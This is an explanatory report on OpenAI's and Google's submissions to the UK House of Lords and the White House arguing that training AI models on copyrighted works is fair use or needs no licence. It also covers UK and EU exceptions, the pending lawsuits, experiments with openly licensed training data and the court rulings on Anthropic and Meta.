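# OpenAI's and Google's public arguments that AI training on copyrighted works is fair use

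## The three filings and the copyright law behind them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google, the maker of Gemini, train their AI models on very large collections of text and images. Much of that material is copyrighted, and both companies argue that they may use a great deal of it without the owners' permission. They made this argument to governments in three documents. The earliest is OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* to a committee of the UK House of Lords, dated 5 December 2023. The other two, both sent to the White House on 13 March 2025, are a letter with proposals by Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, and Google's *Response* (2025) to the US government's request for comments on a planned national AI policy.

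OpenAI argues that nobody can build a leading AI model without copyrighted works, and that restricting training on them would hand the AI race to China. Both companies say such training is lawful, and the complaint that licensing the works is impractical comes mostly from Google. The legal argument depends on an American rule known as fair use, and following it requires some idea of what happens to an article or a book during training.

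### Why training involves copying

Copyright gives an author control over who may copy a work, and a developer cannot train a model without making copies. For example, a program called a crawler downloads a web page containing a newspaper article and stores it. Engineers remove duplicates and junk from the collection and save a cleaned version, which is another copy. Software then splits the text into tokens, short pieces of words that a computer can handle as numbers, and feeds them to the model.

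The model takes statistical information from the article. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that a neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Suppose the article contains the words "the council voted to close the library". The training software gives the network everything before "library" and has it assign a probability to each possible next token. If "library" gets a low probability, the software adjusts the weights slightly so that it gets a higher one next time. OpenAI told the Lords that its models learn from trillions of words and images, and over that many small corrections a network learns grammar, facts and style. Developers want it to generalise, which means handling sentences that were not in the training data.

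A finished model is therefore a very long list of numbers and not a library of texts. The House of Lords (2024) committee that received OpenAI's evidence accepted as much in its report, citing the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz. There are two complications. Models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them. And whatever the model ends up containing, the developer made copies on the way. According to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Copyright Office concluded that assembling a dataset and copying works for training both generally infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. (A chatbot that looks up web pages to answer a question makes further copies after training is over. The Copyright Office treats those separately.)

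### Fair use in the United States

Fair use is a defence of this kind. The copyright owner shows that somebody copied the work, and the person who copied it then argues that the copying was fair. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to consider. Applied to the article about the library, they work roughly like this:

- The purpose and character of the use. The newspaper published the article to inform its readers, and the AI company copied it to adjust a model's weights. If a judge regards that as a new purpose, the use is "transformative", which helps the company. It hurts the company that it sells access to the model. The Copyright Office also discusses unlawful access under this heading, so it may matter whether the crawler found the article on the open web or got it from behind a paywall.
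- The nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the facts free for anyone to use. A report of a council vote is mostly fact, so the company has an easier time here than it would with a short story.
- The amount used. The company copied the whole article, which normally counts against fair use. It can answer that training requires whole texts, and that the public never sees more than a stray phrase of the article in the chatbot's replies, if that is true.
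- The effect on the market. People who ask the chatbot about the library may stop buying the newspaper. The newspaper may also lose a fee, if AI companies would otherwise have paid to license its archive. A more disputed theory, market dilution, is that AI output harms the market for a work by flooding it with competing material, even when no output copies the work itself.

A judge weighs these factors together on the facts of each case, without a formula, so a finding that one company's training was fair does not settle the matter for another that got its texts elsewhere or whose chatbot repeats them more freely. Lehane called fair use a "balanced and predictable framework". It may be balanced, but it is not very predictable, because a developer who relies on it generally trains first and finds out years later, in court, whether the copying was lawful. The rule attracts developers because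 it has no closed list of permitted uses, so a technology that Congress never thought about can still qualify.

### The narrower rules in the UK and the EU

British law has no general fair use rule. It has exceptions for particular purposes, such as quotation, criticism and news reporting, and any other use needs permission, however reasonable it is. The exception relevant to AI covers text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them for patterns. In February 2024 the House of Lords committee described this exception as limited to non-commercial research.

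The government had tried to change this in 2022, when the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright and patents, proposed to permit commercial mining as well. The same Lords committee criticised the plan for undercutting the creative industries' business, and in April 2023 ministers confirmed that they had dropped it. Instead, they set up a working group to write a voluntary code of practice by that summer. The minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that he had hoped the group could develop one by the end of 2023, and that if the talks failed he would consider other means, possibly legislation.

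A developer training a model in Britain for profit might rely on another exception, which covers copies that are only transient or incidental. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University, told the committee that the exception is too narrow to cover large language models, and the head of the Publishers Association agreed. The government would not take a position and preferred to wait for the courts, which openly irritated the committee.

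Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the place where someone makes a copy generally governs that copy. Camrose observed that a person set on infringing could quite easily train a model in another country. In its evidence to a British committee, OpenAI said it believed "copyright law does not forbid training" but did not specify which country's law it meant. Stability AI, which makes an image generator, was more careful in its evidence and claimed fair use only for places like the United States.

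The European Union has gone further than Britain. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it, for profit or not, unless the rights holder has opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. Research organisations mining for scientific purposes need not respect the opt-out.

Richard Mollet of the information company RELX told the House of Lords that the European rule worked tolerably well. In March 2025, Lehane complained that opt-outs made access to data less predictable, especially for small firms. He added that the UK government, which was then considering new rules, preferred the same type of exception. His complaint was a change of tone for OpenAI, since the Lords had counted both it and Google DeepMind among the supporters of opt-outs little more than a year before.

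### The occasion of each filing

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models in general in July 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page, its purpose was to establish what had to happen over the next one to three years for Britain to respond to the models' opportunities and risks. Written submissions were due by 5 September, and OpenAI's evidence is dated three months later. It answers four questions, on the future of the technology, catastrophic risk, regulation and finally copyright, and is mostly about subjects other than copyright. On copyright, the committee had asked, "What are the options for building models without using copyrighted data?" OpenAI replied that training leading models without such data would be impossible, and the press picked up this answer in January 2024.

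In an executive order on 23 January 2025, President Trump gave officials 180 days to draw up an AI Action Plan, a national policy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. On 6 February the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, asked the public for comments on any relevant topic, including intellectual property. OpenAI's and Google's White House filings are both dated 13 March, two days before the 15 March deadline.

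Counts of the comments differ. An early one, in Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), has its figure in the title. In April the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave a round number. The final count is 10,068, from NITRD, the federal computing research programme whose coordination office ran the exercise, and it leaves out duplicates and submissions that were off the subject. (The Copyright Office held a separate consultation on AI in 2023 and also received more than 10,000 comments, so the two are easy to mix up.)

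| Date | Author | Addressee | What the company asked for | Copyright passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | OpenAI | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | No specific change in the law; it stated its position and described its opt-outs | About 480 words in 5 pages |
| 13 March 2025 | Lehane, for OpenAI | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Preserve models' ability to learn from copyrighted works, resist foreign restrictions, weigh in on lawsuits | About 600 words in 15 pages |
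| 13 March 2025 | Google | The same office and the National Science Foundation | Keep "balanced" copyright rules that give access to publicly available data | About 100 words in 12 pages |

Copyright was a small part of all three filings. In OpenAI's 2025 submission, it was one of five subjects, along with state AI laws, export controls, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Google gave it a single paragraph, less than half as long as the one on patents on the next page.

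Neither company asked the White House for a new copyright statute. OpenAI wanted the government to shape international discussions, track how much data American firms could get, open up more government data, and monitor "ongoing litigation", intervening where important principles were at risk. OpenAI was a defendant in some of that litigation. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by the end of October 2026 the United States government was among those that had filed briefs supporting fair use in OpenAI's case.

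### The lawsuits

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, claiming that the company had fed authors' works into its models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December. OpenAI wrote its Lords evidence after the first suit and three weeks before the second. In April 2025, shortly after the White House filings, a dozen similar cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by the middle of that month.

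The potential damages are very large, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted the government's help. Rijo puts the number of works the publishers are asserting at 10.8 million, and the news plaintiffs want damages for each article. American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At $750 each, damages for 10.8 million works would come to $8.1 billion. A real award could be much smaller, because the law treats a compilation as one work and restricts these damages to works that the owner registered in time.

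The main case against Google is older than the Times's suit and has moved more slowly. Law360's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* dates it to 11 July 2023. In November 2024 the court in California combined a suit by visual artists over Imagen, Google's image generator, with another case under that name, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*. The plaintiffs want to represent classes of authors and artists. Judge Eumi Lee, who heard argument on this in February 2026, must first decide whether they may. One difficulty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026), is that Google already holds broad licences for much of what people put on its platforms, so some class members may have given permission and others not.

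Lee had still not ruled in October, when seven textbook authors were also trying to join the case. Google opposed their bid as "too little, too late", and the court set a hearing for 6 January 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026).

The publishers Hachette and Cengage asked to join the California case in January 2026. They later filed a new class action over Gemini in New York with Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow, on 10 July according to The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training*. The Association of American Publishers' *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google* explains that they filed it partly to protect claims that fall outside the California classes. The publishers allege that Google staff had warned internally of "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines" if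 the company trained AI on books that publishers had supplied for sale in its online store.

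## OpenAI's claim that leading models cannot be trained without copyrighted works

In its three-paragraph answer on copyright to the Lords committee, OpenAI first says it expects creative professionals to produce more and better work with AI tools. It then explains that models need a great deal of data, which it gets from publicly available information on the internet, information licensed from third parties, and information from its users and human trainers. "Publicly available" means only that anyone can access the page, and most such pages are in copyright.

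OpenAI argued that copyright protects nearly everything people write or create, from official documents and photographs to blogs, comments on forums and snippets of software. It concluded that training the leading models of the day without copyrighted works would be "impossible". The committee had asked about options for building models without such data. OpenAI discussed only one, training on public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago. It said this might make "an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

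In the last paragraph, OpenAI says that it complies with copyright law, which it believes does not forbid training. It never uses the words "fair use", presumably because Britain has no such rule. It then says that websites can block its crawler, GPTBot, and that artists can ask it to exclude their images from future versions of DALL·E, its image generator. It also mentions a deal with the Associated Press and discussions with other publishers. According to OpenAI, such deals give it material it could not otherwise reach, or let it display content in ways that copyright law would not otherwise allow. It does not present these deals as payment for training on the open web.

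### Copyrighted works and works used without permission

The word "impossible" is ambiguous. OpenAI may have meant only that nearly everything written in living memory is in copyright. Nobody seriously disputes that, because copyright arises automatically and lasts for decades after the author's death. There are exceptions, such as text by US federal employees, which is in the public domain.

Or OpenAI may have meant that developers have to use works without their owners' permission. It needs this much stronger claim to argue that impossibility is a reason to let it train freely, but the stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one. An Associated Press article is in copyright whether or not OpenAI has paid for it. A Wikipedia article is also in copyright, although its authors let everyone reuse it on stated terms. OpenAI's answer leaves out such openly licensed works and considers only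 books and drawings more than a century old as an alternative.

There are a lot of openly licensed works. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe a collection of 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it either in the public domain or openly licensed. They counted a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, so they left out works whose licences forbid commercial use. Cleaning and removing duplicates reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. They then chose how often a model should see each source during training:

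| Source | Usual legal status | Size after cleaning (GB) | Passes in training | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | Public domain | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Program code | In copyright, open software licence | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| Scientific papers (the peS2o collection) | In copyright, Creative Commons licence | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | In copyright, Creative Commons licence | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
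| Web pages with an open licence | Mostly in copyright, Creative Commons licence | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | In copyright, Creative Commons licence | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |
| Scanned books from before 1929 | Public domain | 46 | 1 | 1.2% |

About half of the cleaned text by size comes from public domain sources, and most of that half is patents. Patents are repetitive and make poor training material, so the researchers used only a quarter of them, while they went through the scientific papers six times. Public domain sources supply about a tenth of the tokens in the final mixture, and the rest come from sources that are mostly in copyright and openly licensed. A model trained on this mixture therefore uses copyrighted materials on a massive scale, as OpenAI said any good model must, but it has permission to use them.

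The permission these licences give isn't perfect. People sometimes repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant, and Kandpal and colleagues dropped several sources for this reason, including a large set of YouTube transcripts. Many authors chose an open licence before they knew that someone might train an AI on their work. Most of these licences also require credit to the author, which is easy to include with a dataset but very hard to include in a chatbot's answer.

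### How good the openly licensed models are

Kandpal and colleagues used the mixture to train two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that were trained on the same number of tokens but not restricted to openly licensed data. The table shows some of the results as percentages. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short Python programs, with ten attempts at each.

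| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B (Meta) | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

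Comma beats the Llama models on average and does particularly well on exam questions and code, which fits its training data. It is much worse at everyday scenes. Kandpal and colleagues connect this to a lack of personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. OpenAI's point about blog and forum posts has some force here, because few people put an open licence on their blog. The researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons notice and checked the thousand largest sites by hand. Only 537 passed, and they supplied 58 gigabytes after cleaning.

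Qwen3 performs far better than Comma, but Alibaba trained it on at least 18 times as many tokens, so we can't use the gap to judge how much the licences matter. The gap does suggest that the real obstacle is the supply of text.

Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens are nearly eighty times the cleaned Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times even to reach 2 trillion, and repetition brings diminishing returns. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, though, as about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

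Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained the same models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, on nine datasets under identical conditions. Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection about as large as the Common Pile, gave the weakest results at every size. The researchers used only its English part, so its coverage of many languages can't explain the result. The Comma mixture did better, but still fell short of the best selections of ordinary web pages.

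A third collection, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded set of educational web pages. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) conclude in *MixtureVitae* that capable models don't need indiscriminately scraped copyrighted text, but this is probably too strong. Nezhurina and colleagues found that MixtureVitae's good average came almost entirely from two of the eleven tests, which reward practice with questions and instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. MixtureVitae also contains a lot of text written by other AI models, whose developers may not have had permission for their training data even if the models themselves are permissively licensed. Kandpal and colleagues avoided such text for a similar reason. Nguyen and colleagues also appeal to fair use to justify including some government works, although an openly licensed dataset is supposed to make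 fair use unnecessary.

Work of this kind continued on a small scale in 2026. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. In the researchers' tests, it beat the other open models of its size but not the larger Comma models. Collections also exist in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and colleagues, 2025) presents 154 billion tokens of German text. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch project, follows a stricter rule than Kandpal and colleagues did. It excludes works under "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms, because a court might treat a model as an adaptation. That rule would remove Wikipedia and Stack Exchange from the Common Pile, which together supply 22% of Comma's training tokens.

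None of these models is close to the leading ones of 2026. Comma is comparable to Meta's models from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, which easily beats it, was a small model even when it came out in 2025. So the experiments show that a useful model can be trained without unlicensed text, but they don't refute OpenAI's claim about leading models. They don't support it either, since the researchers had academic budgets and used only free text. A company with OpenAI's money could add licensed books and newspapers to the openly licensed material, which none of these experiments tested.

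### What models lose without particular works

A Norwegian project measured what such books and newspapers would add to a model, after rights holders asked for compensation and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 models with 7 billion weights each. The researchers trained one from scratch on 40 billion words that excluded publishers' books and most newspapers still in copyright, and another on 82 billion words that included them. Both models trained for the same number of steps.

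The model trained on the publishers' works scored 6.7% higher on average across a range of Norwegian language tasks. The researchers then gave the weaker model extra training on one type of material at a time. Newspapers improved it by 6.4% and non-fiction books by 3.2%, while fiction made it 1.4% worse. Fiction also made its writing more varied, though, and the researchers admit they need better tests of creative writing. When they started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the publishers' works made very little difference. Mistral's developers may already have used similar material, or the amount of text may matter more than its source. The researchers couldn't tell, because Mistral does not disclose its training data.

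These results partly favour OpenAI because they show that professional writing is valuable. However, both datasets also contained ordinary web pages, so the project did not compare a model trained on copyrighted works with one trained without them. The Norwegian rights holders had also agreed to the use of their works, but after seeing the results, some wanted to reinterpret the agreements, and the library could not release the models as planned. It trained replacements, leaving out about a billion words of newspaper text, and these performed about as well.

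Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how respecting opt-outs affects a model's performance. They removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 from the FineWeb-Edu dataset, which reduced its tokens by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% on general knowledge tests and the one trained on the filtered dataset averaged 42.8%, which is no real difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

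Part of the explanation is that other sites republish news articles or report the same facts. The researchers still found passages from The New York Times in the filtered data. Medicine was an exception. When the researchers added the blocked medical sites back late in a longer training run, the score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. They don't know whether larger models would show the same pattern, or what would happen if many more sites opted out. The remaining pages were also mostly copyrighted works, whose owners had not objected but had not necessarily given permission. Still, the study suggests that a developer can do without the works of owners who object, at least while those owners are a small minority.

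### The "interesting experiment"

In April 2026 Levine, Duvenaud and Radford published a model trained on old texts, much as OpenAI had imagined. The model, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026), has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then the cutoff for the American public domain. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Alec Radford was also the lead author of OpenAI's early GPT papers.

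For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages, with the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Talkie can even write Python if it sees some examples first, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

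Poor scanning may explain some of the remaining gap. In separate experiments, the researchers found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. If they are right, public domain text could have produced something like ChatGPT, though it would know nothing about the last 95 years.

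OpenAI was therefore right that such a model would not meet most people's needs. Talkie also isn't a completely pure test. Some later text slipped into its training data, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude models to turn it into a conversation partner, so the chat version partly reflects modern training data.

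### The reaction in Britain

When the press reported on OpenAI's evidence in January 2024, The Guardian's headline began "Impossible". Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, paraphrased the argument as a plea not to make stealing a crime, because then the company wouldn't get fabulously rich. Marcus took OpenAI to be claiming that it needed to use works without permission. OpenAI had not quite written that, but its argument depended on it.

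The Lords committee reached a similar view in its report that February. It accepted that language models could be immensely valuable, but did not think this justified violating copyright or the principles behind it. It thought it unfair for technology firms to make a great deal of money from rights holders' work without permission or payment. The committee wanted the government to say whether existing law protected rights holders well enough and, if not, to propose changes instead of waiting years for the courts. It also suggested that the government work with licensing agencies to build large, high-quality training datasets, which would offer an alternative to both unlicensed works and century-old books.

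The UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024 with four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, introduce a broad text and data mining exception, or introduce an exception with an opt-out for rights holders. It preferred the last option. More than a thousand musicians protested against it by releasing *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios, on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed.

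In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI opposed the opt-out and asked instead for the broad exception, on three conditions: developers should obtain their copies lawfully, not pass them on or use them for other purposes, and take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing infringing output. It warned that if opting out became easy, most copyrighted data might become unavailable, leaving "only the wealthiest and already data-rich technology companies" with enough data to train advanced models. It added that requiring licences in advance would slow AI development in Britain.

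This argument differs from the one OpenAI had made to the Lords. If the wealthiest companies could still train advanced models under such rules, then training them would be expensive and bad for competition, but not impossible. OpenAI counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer, although the same response mentions its plan to invest $500 billion in American infrastructure.

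In March 2026 the British government abandoned its proposed copyright exception. It did not adopt the broader exception OpenAI wanted either, so commercial developers in Britain were left with the same rules as when OpenAI wrote to the House of Lords.

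## The claims that training is fair use and that licensing is impractical

OpenAI and Google asked for a new copyright exception in Britain, but in the United States they argue that fair use already permits training. In OpenAI's 2025 submission, Lehane set out the company's legal reasoning in three sentences that follow the fair use factors fairly closely.

He first says that OpenAI trains its models not to "replicate works for consumption by the public". This helps OpenAI on the third fair use factor, the amount used, if judges consider how much of an article reaches the public rather than how much OpenAI copied. A federal appeals court in New York took this approach in 2015, when it allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets to people who searched them.

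Lehane then says that models extract "patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" from works. This argument addresses the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. It also bears on the second, the nature of the work, because copyright doesn't protect grammar or facts.

OpenAI argues that training is transformative because, in Lehane's words, the result is "something wholly new and different". He doesn't specify whether the new thing is the model or the text it generates, which can be quite like a novel even though the model is not.

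Finally, Lehane says that training doesn't erode the commercial value of existing works. This claim concerns the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, and he gives no evidence for it. He never mentions licensing, so he doesn't consider whether authors lose fees that AI companies would otherwise have paid. He also doesn't discuss how OpenAI obtained its copies, an issue over which its rival Anthropic later had to pay $1.5 billion.

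### Google's paragraph on copyright

Google made a shorter and more practical argument to the White House. Its 2025 submission says copyright, privacy and patent law can impede access to training data. Google says exceptions such as fair use and text and data mining have been "critical" to letting AI systems learn from publicly available data. It says these exceptions allow training "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data holders. Its one example on copyright is scientific papers, which AI tools can sift for new hypotheses.

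The example is an easy case because a tool that sifts research papers competes with their authors much less than a chatbot that writes news summaries competes with a newspaper. Google offers no evidence about the effect on rights holders. It also doesn't say which side is weaker in the negotiations it calls imbalanced. Google has more bargaining power than a blogger, although a publisher with a unique archive might hold out for a high price.

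The paragraph mentions neither China nor national security. Google names China only in its discussion of patents, where it warns that foreign entities hold a growing share of AI patents. It raises national security elsewhere in the paper, such as in the sections on export controls and the testing of advanced models. Google does describe AI as a global competition and lists access to data among the policies that would keep America ahead, but only OpenAI argued that America would lose the race to China without fair use.

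Press accounts often merged the two arguments. The summary at the top of Tech Edition's *OpenAI and Google urge US government to allow AI training* (2025) attributes the claim that fair use is crucial for national security to both companies, but the article's first paragraph attributes it only to OpenAI.

### Google's argument against paying for the open web

Google had made a much fuller case a few weeks earlier, in its February 2025 response to the British government's consultation. Google wrote that "training on the open web must be free".

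The fair use argument starts from the idea that training is a "non-expressive" use. The developer copies works only so that software can compute relationships between tokens, and nobody reads the copies for enjoyment or information. Google adds that the finished model contains no copies of its training content. This is too strong as a general statement, because experts in the OpenAI litigation have extracted passages of news articles from models.

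Google then argues that no single work is necessary for training and that the value comes from the whole collection. It says a model needs billions of data points, so paying for each would be "prohibitively complex". Collecting societies, which license many authors' works together, wouldn't solve this, according to Google, because the copyright status of most crawled pages is unknown. Google also cites a paper from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which argues that the usual economic rule of paying for each input according to what it adds doesn't work when anyone can reuse the input without limit.

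Experiments by Fan and colleagues support part of this, since removing the sites that had opted out barely affected their models. However, a collection can be valuable even if no single item in it is. A music streaming service doesn't need any particular song, but it still pays for its catalogue. Google's argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that copyrighted works are unavoidable. If no particular work matters much, a developer can leave out the works of anyone who wants payment.

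In the same consultation, OpenAI opposed letting copyright owners opt out of AI training, but Google accepted an opt-out along with a new exception for commercial research. Google insisted that a website's right to refuse "does not extend to a right to be paid".

A House of Commons committee asked Google for details of its response. In a letter of 2 April 2025, Google (2025) repeated its points about non-expressive use and opt-outs, and warned that strict disclosure rules could expose trade secrets. Google left its demand that training be free out of the letter, but attached the full response.

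Google's policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) has a friendlier tone. Google no longer complains about negotiations and instead writes about "mutually beneficial partnerships". The paper describes paying for specialised, non-public content, and a pilot scheme with websites whose pages help keep the answers from Google's chatbot accurate and current. It also says that responsible developers should let websites opt out of training, which Google's submission to the White House had not mentioned.

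Google still calls training on public web pages a transformative use, "like an art student taking inspiration from walking through a gallery", and wants copyright law to focus on whether a model's output copies an existing work. It prefers to remove infringing output after a complaint, and opposes filters that try to judge whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work. According to Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026), the music industry welcomes rules on output but still insists on permission for training.

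Google's opt-out has also covered only some of its AI training. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* reports court testimony by Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, that the opt-out applied only to DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Google's search division could still train its own AI on pages whose publishers had opted out. Google has since announced more controls over how websites' content appears in its AI search results.

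### The market for licences

Both companies already pay for a lot of content. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page the company keeps updating, mentions partnerships with more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and News Corp. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* mentions agreements with several publishers for "broad data rights".

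Digiday, a trade publication, summed up Google's testimony to British lawmakers as saying that the company would pay for access but not for training. That distinction is less clear in practice. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for organised access to forum posts, most of which anybody can read on the web. Google can say that it is paying for delivery, not for the right to train, but the deal shows that at least some negotiations over web content are manageable.

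Google's argument about scale is better. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year license, with half going to the author. At that price, a million books would cost $5 billion. If each book has 100,000 words, they would provide roughly 130 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. That percentage understates the books' value, because books are better training material than most web pages, but a developer clearly couldn't buy trillions of tokens at such prices, and a start-up couldn't afford even the million books.

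Most of the web also has nobody to negotiate with. The owner of an abandoned blog may be impossible to find, and reaching an agreement would usually cost more than any sensible fee. So licensing is impractical for blogs and forum comments by unknown authors, but practical for newspapers, book publishers and picture agencies, which license their works all the time and are also the owners who are suing.

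The News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, has called for voluntary licensing, and Google told the UK government that it wanted a voluntary market too. The publishers mean that a developer who can't agree on a price must do without the work. Google would let developers train on anything openly available unless the website has opted out, and buy extra material if they choose, so publishers would have much less to sell.

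The US Copyright Office came closer to the publishers' view in its report on training, released in a "pre-publication" version in May 2025. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. In its view, a company goes beyond established fair use when it uses vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted that licensing might not be feasible for every kind of work, but recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

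The Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the report came out. Critics suspected that the report was the reason, and Perlmutter sued to keep her job. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the administration's later brief in the OpenAI case departs from the report on licensing and market dilution.

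### The rulings on Anthropic and Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models was fair use on the facts before them. OpenAI often cites these rulings, but each had limits that matter to the company's own case.

Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had bought. The authors who sued feared that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

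But Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, so the authors could seek damages for the library at trial. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so the amount doesn't measure what a licence to train is worth.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a case brought by thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists. They had sued Meta for downloading their books from "shadow libraries" (collections of pirated texts) and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria found that one fair use factor, the nature of the works, favoured the authors and that the other three favoured Meta. He assessed the downloading together with the training it served, so the piracy weakened Meta's defence less than it had weakened Anthropic's.

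Chhabria disagreed strongly with Alsup about competition. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He expected authors to win many cases on a theory of market dilution. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely argued it and had offered no useful evidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he wrote that courts "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties". Because the case was not a class action, other authors could still sue Meta with better evidence.

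Matthew Sag, a law professor who filed a brief supporting fair use in the OpenAI case, considers the passage on dilution dicta, meaning comments the judge did not need for his decision. He is right, though the theory could still be correct. Because the decision didn't depend on dilution, Chhabria never had to work out how much dilution is too much, or how an author could prove that AI books in general had reduced the sales of a particular novel.

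Both judges rejected the argument that authors had lost licence fees. They considered it circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. The Copyright Office, however, thought lost fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

### The case before Judge Stein

Neither California ruling binds Judge Stein, who must follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court which decided the Google Books case. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* expects the Google Books decision to give him substantial guidance.

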